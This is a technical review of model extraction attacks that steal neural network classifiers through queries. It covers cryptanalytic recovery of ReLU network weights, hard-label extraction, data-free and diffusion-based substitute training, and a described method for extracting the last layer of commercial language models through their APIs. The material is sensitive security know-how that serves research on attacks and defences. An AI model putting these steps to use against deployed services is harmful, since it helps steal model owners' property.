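Oliynyk and colleagues argue that the victim's accuracy is a "limiting factor" for fidelity. When the substitute had the same design as the victim and trained on the same pictures, the best fidelity against the three victims was 90.61%, 93.50% and 96.84%. Each figure was slightly below that victim's accuracy, and fidelity was higher for the more accurate victims.

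The pattern follows from how fidelity divides into right and wrong answers. Let $a_v$ be the victim's accuracy, $c$ the share of its right answers that the substitute reproduces, and $e$ the share of its mistakes that the substitute repeats. Then

$$\text{fidelity} = a_v\,c + (1 - a_v)\,e$$

Since $c$ is usually much larger than $e$, a more accurate victim tends to give a higher fidelity. But fidelity exceeds $a_v$ whenever the substitute repeats more of the victim's mistakes than it makes on images the victim got right. The ResNet-34 in the table repeated 160 of the victim's mistakes and got 141 images wrong that the victim got right. It therefore agreed with the victim on 19 more images than the victim classified correctly, which gave a fidelity of 91.95% against a victim accuracy of 91.76%.

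That margin is tiny, but other cases also exceed the supposed limit. The SVHN substitute had 97.61% fidelity to a victim with 97.36% accuracy. A comparison table in *Attackers Can Do Better* itself includes an earlier attack with 94.09% fidelity to a victim with 93.70% accuracy. A more accurate victim also doesn't always give higher fidelity. The SimpleNet substitute agreed with the 93.61% victim on 91.41% of test images, but with the 97.14% victim on only 90.33%. Oliynyk and colleagues connect this to training, since the SimpleNet and the weaker ResNet had both started from random weights, while the stronger ResNet had not.

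The victim's accuracy is a reasonable guide to how much fidelity an ordinary learning attack will reach, but it isn't an upper bound. Jagielski and colleagues used another method to attack some very inaccurate CIFAR-10 classifiers. The smallest gave the true label on only 29.2% of the test images, and their copy agreed with it on all of them.

### Solving for the weights

That method calculates the victim's weights directly from its outputs, as Tramèr and colleagues had done for logistic regression. It works on networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and the attacker must see the raw scores at 64-bit precision, or about 16 significant digits.

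The attack relies on the sharp bend where a ReLU neuron's contribution, $u \cdot \max(0, w \cdot x + b)$, changes from zero to a sloping line. An input at this bend, where $w \cdot x + b = 0$, is called a critical point.

In the first phase, the attacker picks a straight line through the input space and queries the victim at points along it. The victim's output along this line consists of straight pieces, with a bend wherever a neuron switches on or off. If there is only one bend between two inputs, the attacker can measure the slope at each, extend the two straight pieces and calculate where they meet. The attacker then checks the result with one more query.

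The second phase recovers the incoming weights. At a critical point, the attacker measures how much the slope changes along each input. Every other neuron contributes the same slope on both sides of the bend, so the change comes only from the switching neuron. Suppose its contribution is $3 \cdot \max(0, 2x_1 + 5x_2 + 1)$. The slope changes by 3 × 2 = 6 along the first input and by 3 × 5 = 15 along the second, so the second weight must be 2.5 times the first. The attacker can set the first weight to 1 and write the neuron as $6 \cdot \max(0, x_1 + 2.5x_2 + 0.5)$, which gives the same output for every input. Moving along two inputs at once shows whether their weights have the same sign.

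These measurements do not show on which side of the bend the neuron is active. The attacker finds this out in the third phase by constructing an input that gives every other neuron a sum of 0, then pushing this neuron's sum up and down. Only the push that activates it changes the output. In the fourth phase, the hidden layer is known, so the attacker can find the outgoing weights by solving linear equations.

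For handwritten-digit networks with up to 50,000 weights, the copies agreed with the victim on all 10,000 test images. With 100,000 weights, they disagreed on two. These attacks used between about 150,000 and 1.2 million queries, far more than the 4,000 in the learning attack on CIFAR-10. Errors became more common in larger networks because roughly one slope measurement in 10,000 failed, which made the neuron's constant $b$ wrong. Jagielski and colleagues corrected most of these errors by keeping the calculated first-layer weights and training the remaining parameters. In their worst case, this raised fidelity from 80% to 99.75%. Adversarial examples made on the repaired copies always fooled the victims.

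### Measuring near-equivalence

Computers round their numbers, so even these attacks rarely reproduce a network exactly. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, therefore defined a goal just short of functional equivalence. A victim $f$ and a copy $g$ are $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs $S$ if

$$\Pr_{x \in S}\left[\,|f(x) - g(x)| \le \varepsilon\,\right] \ge 1 - \delta$$

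Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference in raw output that the tester accepts, and $\delta$ is the share of inputs on which the difference may exceed $\varepsilon$. If both are 0, the two networks are functionally equivalent on $S$.

Matching a victim's numerical outputs can be a much stricter standard than matching its labels. Carlini and colleagues copied a digit-recognition network with about 100,000 weights in less than an hour, using around 3 million queries, and the copy's output was never off by more than about 0.00000004. On a network of the same size, the method that had previously achieved near-perfect label agreement left errors of up to about 34.

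Carlini and colleagues treated extraction as a form of codebreaking. A codebreaker who can choose messages and see them encrypted tries to work out the secret key, and here the weights are the key. Unlike ciphers, neural networks aren't designed to resist this kind of attack. But the attacker had to know the architecture, send any input they liked, and see complete raw outputs calculated with 64-bit precision. The network also had to have a single output and use only ReLU neurons. Carlini and colleagues considered only the ReLU condition fundamental, and later work has relaxed some of the others.

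### Deeper networks and hard labels

For several years, attacks of this kind stalled at the third hidden layer. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) found two causes. In deeper layers, the collected critical points often do not provide enough independent equations to determine all the weights, and bends from later layers can look as if they belong to the layer under attack. After addressing both problems, they extracted networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each. With 16 neurons per layer, the complete attack failed at the seventh layer.

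Their results also show that a count of recovered weights can be misleading. The copy of their CIFAR-10 network had 99.90% of the weights that affect the output, but on more than a quarter of the input space, the output depended on at least one missing weight. Nearly all of the network's weights are in the first layer, which the attack recovered completely, so a few missing weights in later layers barely lowered the percentage.

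Hard labels make the problem harder because the attacker can't look for bends in the raw output, only in the decision boundary, where the victim's answer changes from one class to another. The first attack to do this, in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024), needed roughly twice as many queries for each additional neuron. Researchers then proposed a method whose query count would grow far more slowly, but Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, objected that it depends on seeing every neuron switch between active and inactive. Some neurons in trained networks are almost always active, and finding inputs that make them inactive becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. Ito and colleagues instead infer such a neuron's weights from its effect on the next layer.

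*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, September 2026) reported the first complete hard-label extraction of trained deep networks without any inside access. The victim networks classified digits or clothes and had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. The copies agreed with them on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random inputs, the kind of input on which copies made by training tend to do badly. Extraction took about 5 billion queries for a network with four hidden layers and more than 100 billion for one with six.

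With hard labels, the definition of near-equivalence has to change too. Multiplying all the raw scores by the same positive number leaves every label unchanged, so the attacker cannot learn the scale of the scores. Ito and colleagues therefore define near-equivalence as a fidelity threshold, where the copy's labels must match the victim's on at least a share $1 - \varepsilon$ of inputs from a stated distribution.

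Other work in 2026 extended these attacks to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) includes tests on a version of one such network, LeNet-5. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, removed the need to know a small convolutional network's architecture in advance. The weights recovered for a neuron are zero wherever its filter does not reach, so the attacker can use their pattern to work out the filter's size and how far it moves at each step. The researchers identified the architecture correctly in every network they tested, with either raw outputs or hard labels.

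These methods are still far from working on most commercial models. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), a paper on measuring a chip's power consumption, notes that the efficient query attacks still depend on high-precision arithmetic, typically 64-bit, and on relatively small or simple networks. It rules them out for the larger convolutional networks it studies, which use 16-bit arithmetic.

### One layer of a language model

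An attacker can also aim for a single part of a model and recover that part precisely. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did this with commercial language models from OpenAI. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, the model first condenses the text so far into a list of $h$ numbers, $v$. Its last layer, a table of weights $W$, turns these into a raw score for every token in the vocabulary:

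$$z = W \cdot v$$

The vocabulary is much larger than $h$, and an attacker can exploit this. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while $h$ is typically a few thousand. If $h$ were 2 and the vocabulary had three tokens, every list of scores would lie on one plane in three-dimensional space, and an attacker who collected enough lists would notice it. Carlini and colleagues similarly collected the scores for many random prompts and counted the independent directions they contained, which gave them $h$, the width of the model. The directions also reveal $W$, except for an unknown mixing of its $h$ columns. No attacker can completely undo this mixing from outputs alone, just as no attacker can determine the scale of a ReLU neuron.

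The companies did not show customers the raw scores, but some interfaces returned the probabilities of the top few tokens and let customers add a bonus to the score of any token. A large enough bonus lifted a token into the top few, where an attacker could read its probability and correct for the bonus.

Carlini and colleagues extracted the whole last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, and found that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They determined the width of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200, and estimated that extracting its last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI confirmed that the attack worked, and both OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive.

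This attack would score nothing on task accuracy or fidelity, because the stolen layer can't answer a prompt. In LLaMA 7B, an open model used to test the method, the layer contains about 131 million of the roughly 7 billion weights, or about 2%. The attack succeeded because it aimed to recover only that layer, and success was measured by how closely the recovered weights matched the real ones after allowing for the unavoidable mixing. Carlini and colleagues saw no way to extend the existing attacks on ReLU networks to the rest of such a model. A language model accepts tokens, so an attacker can't make the tiny input changes needed to measure slopes. It also has parts that these attacks can't handle, is far larger than any network they have extracted, and returns less precise outputs.

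### Why these attackers need the victim

A thief who wants a good classifier of animals and vehicles can pay people to label photographs, and their labels may be better than the victim's. Better labels don't help an attacker on reconnaissance, who needs to learn how the victim behaves, including where it fails. Human annotators would have correctly labelled most of the 824 images that the SimpleNet victim got wrong, but their labels would not have revealed its errors. Another model might share some of those mistakes, but the attacker could not know which ones without querying the victim. Similarly, only the victim's outputs carry information about its weights, since another network trained on the same data would have different ones.

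## What the attacker must already have: data like the victim's

Most published attacks that aim for accuracy assume that the attacker already holds suitable inputs, although an attacker who only wants an accurate classifier has other ways to get one. Jagielski and colleagues, for example, attacked an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures, and gave their attacker the ImageNet training photographs without the labels. Shafran and colleagues argue that published attacks aimed at accuracy succeed mainly because the attacker holds in-distribution data, which the victim does little more than label.

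### Data and query policy

Shafran and colleagues describe an attacker as a triple $(\mathcal{D}_{IND}, \mathcal{D}_{OOD}, \Pi)$: the in-distribution data the attacker holds, the other data they can draw on, and their query policy, which is the rule for choosing what to send to the victim. New attacks often change all three at once, so a higher score may come from a better policy or simply from better images.

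*Attackers Can Do Better*, by Oliynyk and colleagues, reports results that can be used to compare the effects of query policy and data. In one attack, the victim had 93.61% task accuracy, and a ResNet-18 substitute was trained on 10,000 of its hard labels. The substitute reached 73.72% when the queries were randomly chosen synthetic pictures, and 78.51% when active learning chose them. Random photographs from CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, gave 84.83%, and random photographs from the victim's own training set gave 92.01%. Compared with random synthetic pictures, active learning therefore added about 5 points, the CINIC-10 photographs about 11, and the victim's training photographs about 18.

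Shafran and colleagues use a toy classifier to explain why an attacker might learn little from other data. It takes two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and gives one answer above the line $y = \alpha x$ and another below it. Only inputs with $x$ between 20 and 80 matter for the task, but the attacker doesn't know this and can send anything from 0 to 100. If the same line runs through the whole range, the only unknown is its slope $\alpha$. A query at $x = 5$ is then as useful as one at $x = 50$, and two points are enough.

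Suppose the line stays the same between 20 and 80, but a different line, with its own slope and intercept, replaces it on each side. The attacker then has 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 unknowns and needs at least six points. With two new lines on each side, there are 1 + 4 × 2 = 9 unknowns, and the attacker needs at least ten points. The task has not changed, and an attacker who knew to query between 20 and 80 would still need only two points.

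From this, Shafran and colleagues argue more generally that an attacker who can recognise in-distribution inputs and knows their labels can already do the victim's task. By the same argument, an attacker who can recognise these inputs but has no labels needs the victim only for labelling, and one who can't recognise them wastes queries on inputs unrelated to the task.

That last step assumes that answers outside the task region reveal nothing about the region inside it. This is true by construction in the toy example, but a real network uses the same weights to produce both kinds of answer, so how much one reveals about the other has to be measured experimentally.

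### What a share of the training data is worth

Shafran and colleagues experimented mainly with two victims, a ResNet-34 for CIFAR-10 and BERT, a language network they had trained further on MNLI. In the MNLI task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They gave the attacker a random share of the victim's own training data without labels. The attacker sent these examples to the victim and trained a substitute on the soft labels that came back.

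| Attacker's share of the training data | Task accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Task accuracy, MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.21% | 77.85% |
| 50% | 92.09% | 81.94% |
| *Victim* | *95.54%* | *83.64%* |

Easier tasks needed less data. For classifying house numbers (SVHN) or the sentiment of short texts, 5% of the training data was enough for a good copy. The size of the victim network made hardly any difference.

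Next, they let the attacker add other inputs until the total number of queries equalled the size of the victim's training set. For CIFAR-10, these were house numbers, photographs from CIFAR-100 (a related dataset with a hundred other classes) or images of random pixels. For MNLI, they were strings of random letters, real words in random order or sentences from Wikipedia. The extra queries helped most when the attacker started with little of the training data. On CIFAR-10, they improved an attacker with 1% of the training data by up to 50%, but an attacker with half of it gained at most 1.4 points.

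Shafran and colleagues conclude that out-of-distribution data have only a minor effect. This fits an attacker with 25,000 suitable photographs, but not one with 500. With 500 training photographs and enough images of house numbers to fill the budget, the substitute reached 75.33% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With 5,000 training photographs and nothing else, it reached 79.21%, so the house numbers, which show no animals or vehicles, made up for most of the missing 4,500 photographs. Even adding random pixels to the 5,000 photographs raised accuracy to 82.56%.

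### How similar the data must be

Researchers already had doubts about the attacker's data in 2019. That year, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz published Knockoff Nets, an attack that queries a victim with large numbers of ordinary photographs, whatever the victim's task. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), Atli, Szyller and colleagues asked whether the attack was a realistic threat. They repeated it with 100,000 ImageNet photographs against five victims that returned soft labels.

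| Victim's task | Victim's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in 256 categories | 74.6% | 72.2% |
| Bird species | 77.2% | 70.9% |
| Traffic signs | 98.1% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 88.2% |
| Disease in retinal images | 71.1% | 53.5% |

The attack worked, but it did worst on the retinal images, which look least like ImageNet. It did better on the 256 categories of objects, 42% of which are also ImageNet classes. Shared classes explain only part of the pattern, since the traffic signs share no classes with ImageNet and the substitute still came within 3.3 points of the victim on them.

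Atli and colleagues found that the attack became weaker if the victim returned hard labels, if the substitute had a different design from the victim, or if the queries were less varied. They also built a filter that recognised up to 99% of the attacker's queries as unlike the victim's data. Neither this filter nor earlier ones would help against an attacker whose pictures came from the same distribution as the victim's data, and such an attacker would also get a better copy. Atli and colleagues therefore doubted the attack in its original form, but considered an attacker with better data a serious threat.

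In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of similarity more directly. They attacked one CIFAR-10 victim, which had a task accuracy of 95.5%, using three other datasets. CIFAR-100 gave a substitute with 93.5% accuracy, house numbers at most 66.6%, and the handwritten digits of MNIST at most 37.2%. They attribute CIFAR-100's success largely to its source, which is the same large collection of tiny images that CIFAR-10 came from.

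This result is a problem for the argument of Shafran and colleagues. They treat CIFAR-100 as out-of-distribution, which means that an attacker with no in-distribution photographs came within two points of the victim. If CIFAR-100 instead counts as in-distribution because it is so similar, the argument holds, but it risks becoming true by definition, since "in-distribution" could then mean any data that work. A more defensible version is that the attacker needs data similar to the victim's, and learns less from each query the less similar the data are.

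How similar the attacker's data must be to the victim's depends on the task. When Truong and colleagues sent random inputs to a victim trained on house numbers, the substitute still classified more than 84% of real house numbers correctly. They suggest that telling digits apart is simple enough for a network to learn from almost any inputs. This is close to the first version of the toy example, where the same line runs everywhere and any query helps to find it.

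Using more data can also compensate for using less similar data. The 3.4 million unrelated photographs that Correia-Silva and colleagues used gave a more accurate substitute (94.0%) than 269,000 photographs related to the victim's task (90.0%). Oliynyk and colleagues object that this doesn't show that unrelated data are as good, since there were more than twelve times as many unrelated photographs. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) cites the same attack as proof that "even random data" can work, though the data were random only in that nobody had selected them for the task. They were real photographs, with the edges, textures and objects that an image classifier needs to recognise.

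### A victim with false answers for unfamiliar inputs

To test whether attackers depend on the victims' answers to unfamiliar inputs, Shafran and colleagues modified their victims. For every query, the original network computes its probabilities with the softmax at temperature 2, which lowers its confidence. If the highest probability exceeds a chosen threshold, the customer receives the original answer. Otherwise, a second module returns a false one.

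The false answers need to look genuine. For each class, the researchers collected the raw scores that the victim gives to training examples of that class and fitted a statistical distribution to them, so that the module can draw new scores from it. They also placed five anchor points in each class, spread among its training examples, and linked each anchor to another class. An unfamiliar input gets an answer typical of the class linked to its nearest anchor. Similar inputs therefore tend to get similar answers, so the attacker finds boundaries between classes that look ordinary but are unrelated to the task. The substitutes learned some of these boundaries, agreeing with the false answers more often than chance.

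In principle, this isolates a single factor. The answers to familiar inputs stay the same, so any fall in the substitute's accuracy shows how much the attacker had been learning from unfamiliar ones. The fall was large on CIFAR-10, where extra queries lost much or all of their value and some attackers ended up worse off than if they had sent only their in-distribution pictures. Even an attacker with 20 million synthetic queries did much worse.

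The effect was weaker on MNLI when the extra queries were Wikipedia sentences or real words in random order. Such inputs share many common words with the real task, so the victim classified them with high confidence and its original answers passed the threshold. The same overlap may help explain why, as *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* reports, random text can be enough to copy a service built on BERT.

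In practice, the separation is imperfect, because the victim is also unsure about some real photographs. The stricter the threshold, the more of them get false answers:

| Confidence threshold (at temperature 2) | CIFAR-10 test photographs with false answers | Modified victim's task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 95.5% |
| 75% | 7.4% | 91.4% |
| 90% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 95% | 40.5% | 60.4% |
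| 99% | 99.7% | 2.32% |

At the strictest setting, the victim scores below the 10% expected from random guessing because the module is built to avoid the right class. At a threshold of 95%, some of the attacker's in-distribution pictures probably get false labels too, so unfamiliar inputs may not account for all of the damage. The results at lower thresholds are better evidence. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and present the modification as a measuring device, not as a defence.

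Ordinary victims have no such module. The experiment shows that attackers with little suitable data depend on what they can learn from a victim's answers to unfamiliar inputs. The attacks on unmodified victims show that attackers can often learn a good deal from these answers. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge this when they say that attackers can "sometimes" need less data.

Another part of their case is weaker because it depends on the choice of temperature. They wanted to estimate how rarely an attacker without prior knowledge would find a useful query by chance, and counted a random input as in-distribution if the victim was more than 90% confident about it. At the ordinary temperature of 1, 59% of random images passed this test on CIFAR-10, and 45% of random texts passed on MNLI. At temperature 2, the shares fell to 0.00001% and 0.01%, and their main argument uses these lower figures.

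Raising the temperature makes the test stricter without changing the pictures or which class the victim ranks first. A picture with a confidence of 90% at temperature 2 would have one of about 98.8% to 99.9% at temperature 1, depending on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. An estimate that drops from more than half to one in ten million after such a change mostly measures the choice of threshold. The 59% figure is no better, because it would mean that most random images resemble photographs of animals and vehicles. Neither number measures how often a random query is useful.

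### Attacks without any real data

Data-free attacks seem to contradict the whole argument. Truong and colleagues train two networks side by side. One is the substitute, or student. The other is a generator, which turns lists of random numbers into pictures. The student learns to match the victim on these pictures, while the generator learns to make pictures on which the two disagree:

$$\min_{S}\,\max_{G}\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\,\sum_{k}\left|v_k(G(z)) - s_k(G(z))\right|\,\right]$$

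Here $z$ is the list of random numbers, $G(z)$ is the picture made from it, and $v_k$ and $s_k$ are the raw scores that the victim and the student give to class $k$. The interface returns only probabilities, but their logarithms differ from the raw scores by the same amount for every class. The raw scores of these victims average close to zero, so the attacker can recover the scores by subtracting the average logarithm from each logarithm.

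The generator's training is harder, because the attacker needs to know how the victim's answer would change if the picture changed slightly. The attacker could calculate this from the victim's weights, but without them has to estimate it by sending the picture, sending it again with a small random alteration, and comparing the answers. The estimate is crude but takes only two queries for each picture used to train the generator. For each of those pictures, the student trains on five others at one query each, so 5/7 of the queries, or 71%, go directly into training the student.

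This attack reached 88.1% accuracy with 20 million queries and 89.9% with 30 million against the CIFAR-10 victim, which had 95.5% accuracy. On house numbers, it reached 95.2% with only 2 million queries, compared with the victim's 96.2%. These totals exclude the queries spent finding good settings, to which the attack seems to be sensitive.

So an attacker can do without in-distribution data. The victim is also more than a labelling oracle in this attack, because the attacker uses its answers to make the pictures. Shafran and colleagues accept that the attack works, but claim that an attacker needs either prior knowledge or a very large number of queries. Twenty million queries is 400 for every photograph in the victim's training set. Whether that is worth paying for depends on the price per query.

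Data-free attacks fail on small query budgets. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested five earlier methods, with 5,000 hard-label queries each, against a CIFAR-10 victim with 93.92% accuracy. The best reached 12.57%, barely above guessing.

### Pictures from a public generator

Oliynyk and colleagues reply that a data-free attack doesn't need millions of queries. Instead of training a generator through the victim, they used Stable Diffusion, a public model that makes pictures from written descriptions. They produced a training set of 45,000 synthetic pictures of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, sent them to their three victims and trained substitutes on the hard labels. For comparison, they did the same with 45,000 photographs from CINIC-10 and 45,000 from CIFAR-10 itself. The ResNet-18 substitutes reached these accuracies:

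| Attacker's pictures | Victim with 91.76% accuracy | Victim with 93.61% accuracy | Victim with 97.14% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 78.88% | 77.10% | 73.81% |
| CINIC-10 | 87.59% | 89.43% | 91.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.28% | 95.29% | 95.39% |

Better victims gave substitutes that were as good or better when the queries were real photographs, but the best victim gave the worst substitute when they were synthetic pictures. More synthetic pictures didn't always help. Against the best victim, the substitute's accuracy fell from 71.97% with 5,000 queries to 69.01% with 20,000, then rose to 73.81% with 45,000.

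The attack used less than 1/400 of the queries that Truong and colleagues needed, but lost about 9 to 14 points of accuracy. The attacker also no longer has to collect photographs of common things, which weakens the claim that data access limits such attacks.

However, the attacker still had to know the victim's classes in order to describe them, and something about what belonged in each. The description "bird photo" produced birds of the same size and colour, so Oliynyk and colleagues used 32 descriptions for that class, from cassowaries to nuthatches. They changed "airplane" to "plane" because "airplane" always gave the same type of aircraft in flight. They also warn that subcategories such as bird species could mislead a substitute if the attacker doesn't know which ones the victim's data contain.

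These simple synthetic pictures led attackers to overestimate their success. After just 1,000 queries, the ResNet-18 substitutes correctly classified 93% to 96% of the synthetic pictures set aside for checking, but only 66% to 67% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs.

The descriptions also supplied most of the labels, since a picture generated from a description of a frog probably shows one. On the held-out synthetic pictures, the three victims gave the class named in the description 88.46%, 91.40% and 96.78% of the time. The attacker therefore knew nearly all of the labels in advance, at least for the best victim.

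Shi and colleagues show how accurate a substitute can be with this knowledge before it uses any of the victim's answers. They had Stable Diffusion make 200,000 pictures from descriptions such as "a photo of a church", using the class names of the dataset they were attacking. They then trained a ResNet-18 on these pictures, with the class in each description as the label. On CIFAR-10 it reached 80.6% accuracy. After that, they queried the victim, which had an accuracy of about 94%, for hard labels. The substitute's accuracy was about 81.5% with 5,000 queries and 87.86% with 200,000.

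The paper reports that this attack beats earlier methods by an average of 27.37% with one hundredth of the queries. But the copy already had nearly all of its 5,000-query accuracy before the first query. The comparison mostly shows that a public generator is a better source of training data than a generator that has to learn everything from the victim. It is much weaker evidence of how quickly an attacker can copy a victim.

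The victim's labels helped more on CIFAR-100, a harder task, where 150,000 queries raised the substitute's accuracy from 45.5% to 60.51%. The victim's own accuracy was 79.89%. Soft labels also helped more than hard ones, and 5,000 of them raised the CIFAR-10 substitute to 88.8%. Querying the victim therefore still helps an attacker who has a generator, but only the improvement over the substitute's starting accuracy should be credited to the victim.

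### Weights that somebody else has trained

Pretrained weights raise the same question. Oliynyk and colleagues' ResNet-18 substitute had already trained on ImageNet, so it could recognise many kinds of object before the attack began. Their SimpleNet substitute started from random weights. When both trained on 1,000 synthetic pictures labelled by the victim whose accuracy was 91.76%, the ResNet-18 reached 66.20% and the SimpleNet 22.65%. With 45,000 pictures, the ResNet-18 reached between 74% and 79%, depending on the victim, and the SimpleNet between 51% and 68%. The two networks also differ in size and design, so pretraining may not account for the whole gap.

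Pretraining also helps with real photographs. With 1,000 of the same victim's training photographs, the SimpleNet substitute reached 50.26% and the ResNet-18 82.20%. An experiment that gives the attacker pretrained weights and varies only the pictures will therefore understate the attacker's prior knowledge. Atli and colleagues used pretrained substitutes throughout, as did Knockoff Nets.

Larger pretrained models seem to make this advantage bigger. *Examining the Threat Landscape* (2025) tests attackers who start from a foundation model, meaning a large network that has already trained on a massive general dataset. Such a model greatly strengthened the attack, even when the victim's owner had not used one. Victims built on foundation models were also easier to copy than victims built on conventional image networks. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the more accurate victims were also the ones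 with which the substitute agreed most. (Some of that extra agreement would follow from accuracy alone.)

### Prior knowledge from a third party

If Shafran and colleagues are claiming that attackers must collect in-distribution data themselves, generators and pretrained weights refute that claim for common subjects. Anyone can download a generator and a pretrained network, name ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and get a working classifier without any photographs of their own.

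The same experiments support the claim that most of the substitute's accuracy comes from somewhere other than the victim. Stable Diffusion can draw a frog because its developers trained it on many varied images, and a ResNet-18 with ImageNet weights has learned from the photographs in ImageNet. In both cases the attacker uses prior knowledge that other people gathered and made public. A competitor who never queries the victim can use the same generator and weights, so the accuracy they provide does not come from the victim.

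The data-free attack of Truong and colleagues is the better counterexample, because its generator and student learn only from the victim's answers. The attacker still has to know the image size the victim accepts and that a convolutional network suits the task, but this is a much smaller requirement than having a collection of photographs.

Public generators and weights help most with subjects that are common in public collections. Shi and colleagues tested theirs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and subsets of ImageNet, and Oliynyk and colleagues on CIFAR-10, all of which show everyday things. Truong and colleagues point out that the most valuable models are often those whose training data are hardest to collect. For such a model, a public generator may be unable to produce realistic inputs, and the attacker may not know how to describe them. The closest case is the retinal images tested by Atli and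 colleagues, where 100,000 ImageNet photographs, a pretrained network and the victim's full probabilities produced a substitute with 53.5% accuracy, compared with the victim's 71.1%.

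## What the victim's answers add to ordinary labels

Suppose an attacker already holds a large collection of pictures much like those the victim trained on. The pictures have no labels, and the victim will supply them. Shafran and colleagues argue that such an attacker gets little else from the victim. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To match the victim's task accuracy with a reasonable number of queries, an attacker needs in-distribution inputs.
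2. For an attacker who has these inputs, the victim's answers are worth no more than true labels.
3. The attacker can get true labels somewhere else.
4. So an attacker with labelled in-distribution data can reach the victim's accuracy without querying it.

The premise that attackers need in-distribution inputs mainly extends the argument to every attacker who wants accuracy. Public generators and data-free attacks have already weakened this premise. Whether attackers can get labels elsewhere depends largely on price, and Shafran and colleagues make an exception for fields such as medicine, where the victim may be the cheapest source. Experiments can directly test the remaining premise, that the victim supplies only labels.

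The conclusion itself follows from a basic rule of probability:

$$P(x, y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x)$$

Here $x$ is a picture and $y$ is its label. Dividing the probability of each combination of picture and label by the probability of the picture gives the probability of each label for that picture, which is what a classifier computes. The rule doesn't show how many labels an attacker needs.

All of this concerns attackers who want accuracy. An attacker who wants fidelity still needs the victim's answers, and Shafran and colleagues exclude such attackers from their study.

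### The same inputs with three kinds of label

Shafran and colleagues tested the second premise on their CIFAR-10 and MNLI victims. They gave the attacker a random share of the victim's training data and trained three substitutes on the same inputs, one with the victim's soft labels, one with its hard labels and one with the true labels. The three reached nearly the same accuracy, and they learned at about the same speed when the attacker had 30% or 60% of the training data. With 5%, soft labels gave some advantage.

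This evidence is weaker than it looks because the victim had trained on these inputs. It probably gave most of them their true labels with high confidence, which would make the three sets of labels almost identical.

Results from Oliynyk and colleagues fit this explanation. They trained substitutes on 45,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs with hard labels from three victims of different accuracy:

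| Substitute | Victim with 91.76% accuracy | Victim with 93.61% accuracy | Victim with 97.14% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 90.27% | 90.45% | 90.12% |
| ResNet-18 | 95.28% | 95.29% | 95.39% |
| ResNet-34 | 96.29% | 96.67% | 96.49% |

A better victim didn't consistently produce a better substitute. This is what one would expect if all three victims mostly returned the labels they had trained on. With CINIC-10 photographs, however, the ResNet-18 substitutes did improve as the victim improved, and the victims resembled annotators who make different numbers of mistakes.

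Shafran and colleagues also compared soft and hard labels for attackers who used other pictures to fill the rest of their query budget. The first column below gives the attacker's share of the CIFAR-10 training data.

| Share of training data | Other queries | Accuracy with hard labels | Accuracy with soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Random pixels | 26.43% | 47.24% |
| 1% | House numbers | 68.14% | 75.33% |
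| 10% | Random pixels | 81.31% | 82.56% |

Soft labels helped a great deal when the attacker had few suitable photographs and the other queries looked nothing like them. Most of this advantage disappeared when the attacker had 10% of the training data. The table has no column for true labels because a square of random pixels doesn't belong to any of the ten classes of animals and vehicles, so ordinary labels can't replace the victim's answers to such queries.

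Other researchers have been more positive about soft labels. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, who cite six papers, every paper on copying image classifiers that compared soft labels (probabilities) with hard ones found that soft labels gave better substitutes. The difference can be large. In Atli and colleagues' attack on a CIFAR-10 victim, switching from soft to hard labels lowered the substitute's accuracy from 88.2% to 53.6%.

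This conflicts less with the three-way comparison than it seems to. Five of the six papers queried the victim with unrelated or synthetic pictures, for which Shafran and colleagues also found soft labels useful. The sixth used the victim's original data but measured fidelity. The six papers show that hiding the probabilities weakens many attacks, but not that a victim's soft labels are better than true labels for an attacker who has suitable photographs.

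### A victim trained on a billion pictures

Jagielski and colleagues did make that comparison. Their victim was a network with 193 million weights, trained on a billion private Instagram pictures, that correctly labelled 84.2% of ImageNet's test photographs. The attacker had ImageNet's 1.3 million public training photographs and asked the victim for soft labels on either a tenth of them or all of them. ImageNet already has labels, so the researchers could train the same networks on those instead. They counted the attack as successful only if the victim's labels produced the better model.

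They did in every case. The figures below are top-5 accuracies, the share of test photographs whose true label was among the model's five highest-ranked classes.

| Substitute | Share of photographs with labels | ImageNet's own labels | Victim's soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 10% | 81.86% | 82.71% |
| ResNet-200 | 10% | 83.50% | 84.81% |
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 92.45% | 93.00% |
| ResNet-200 | 100% | 93.70% | 94.26% |

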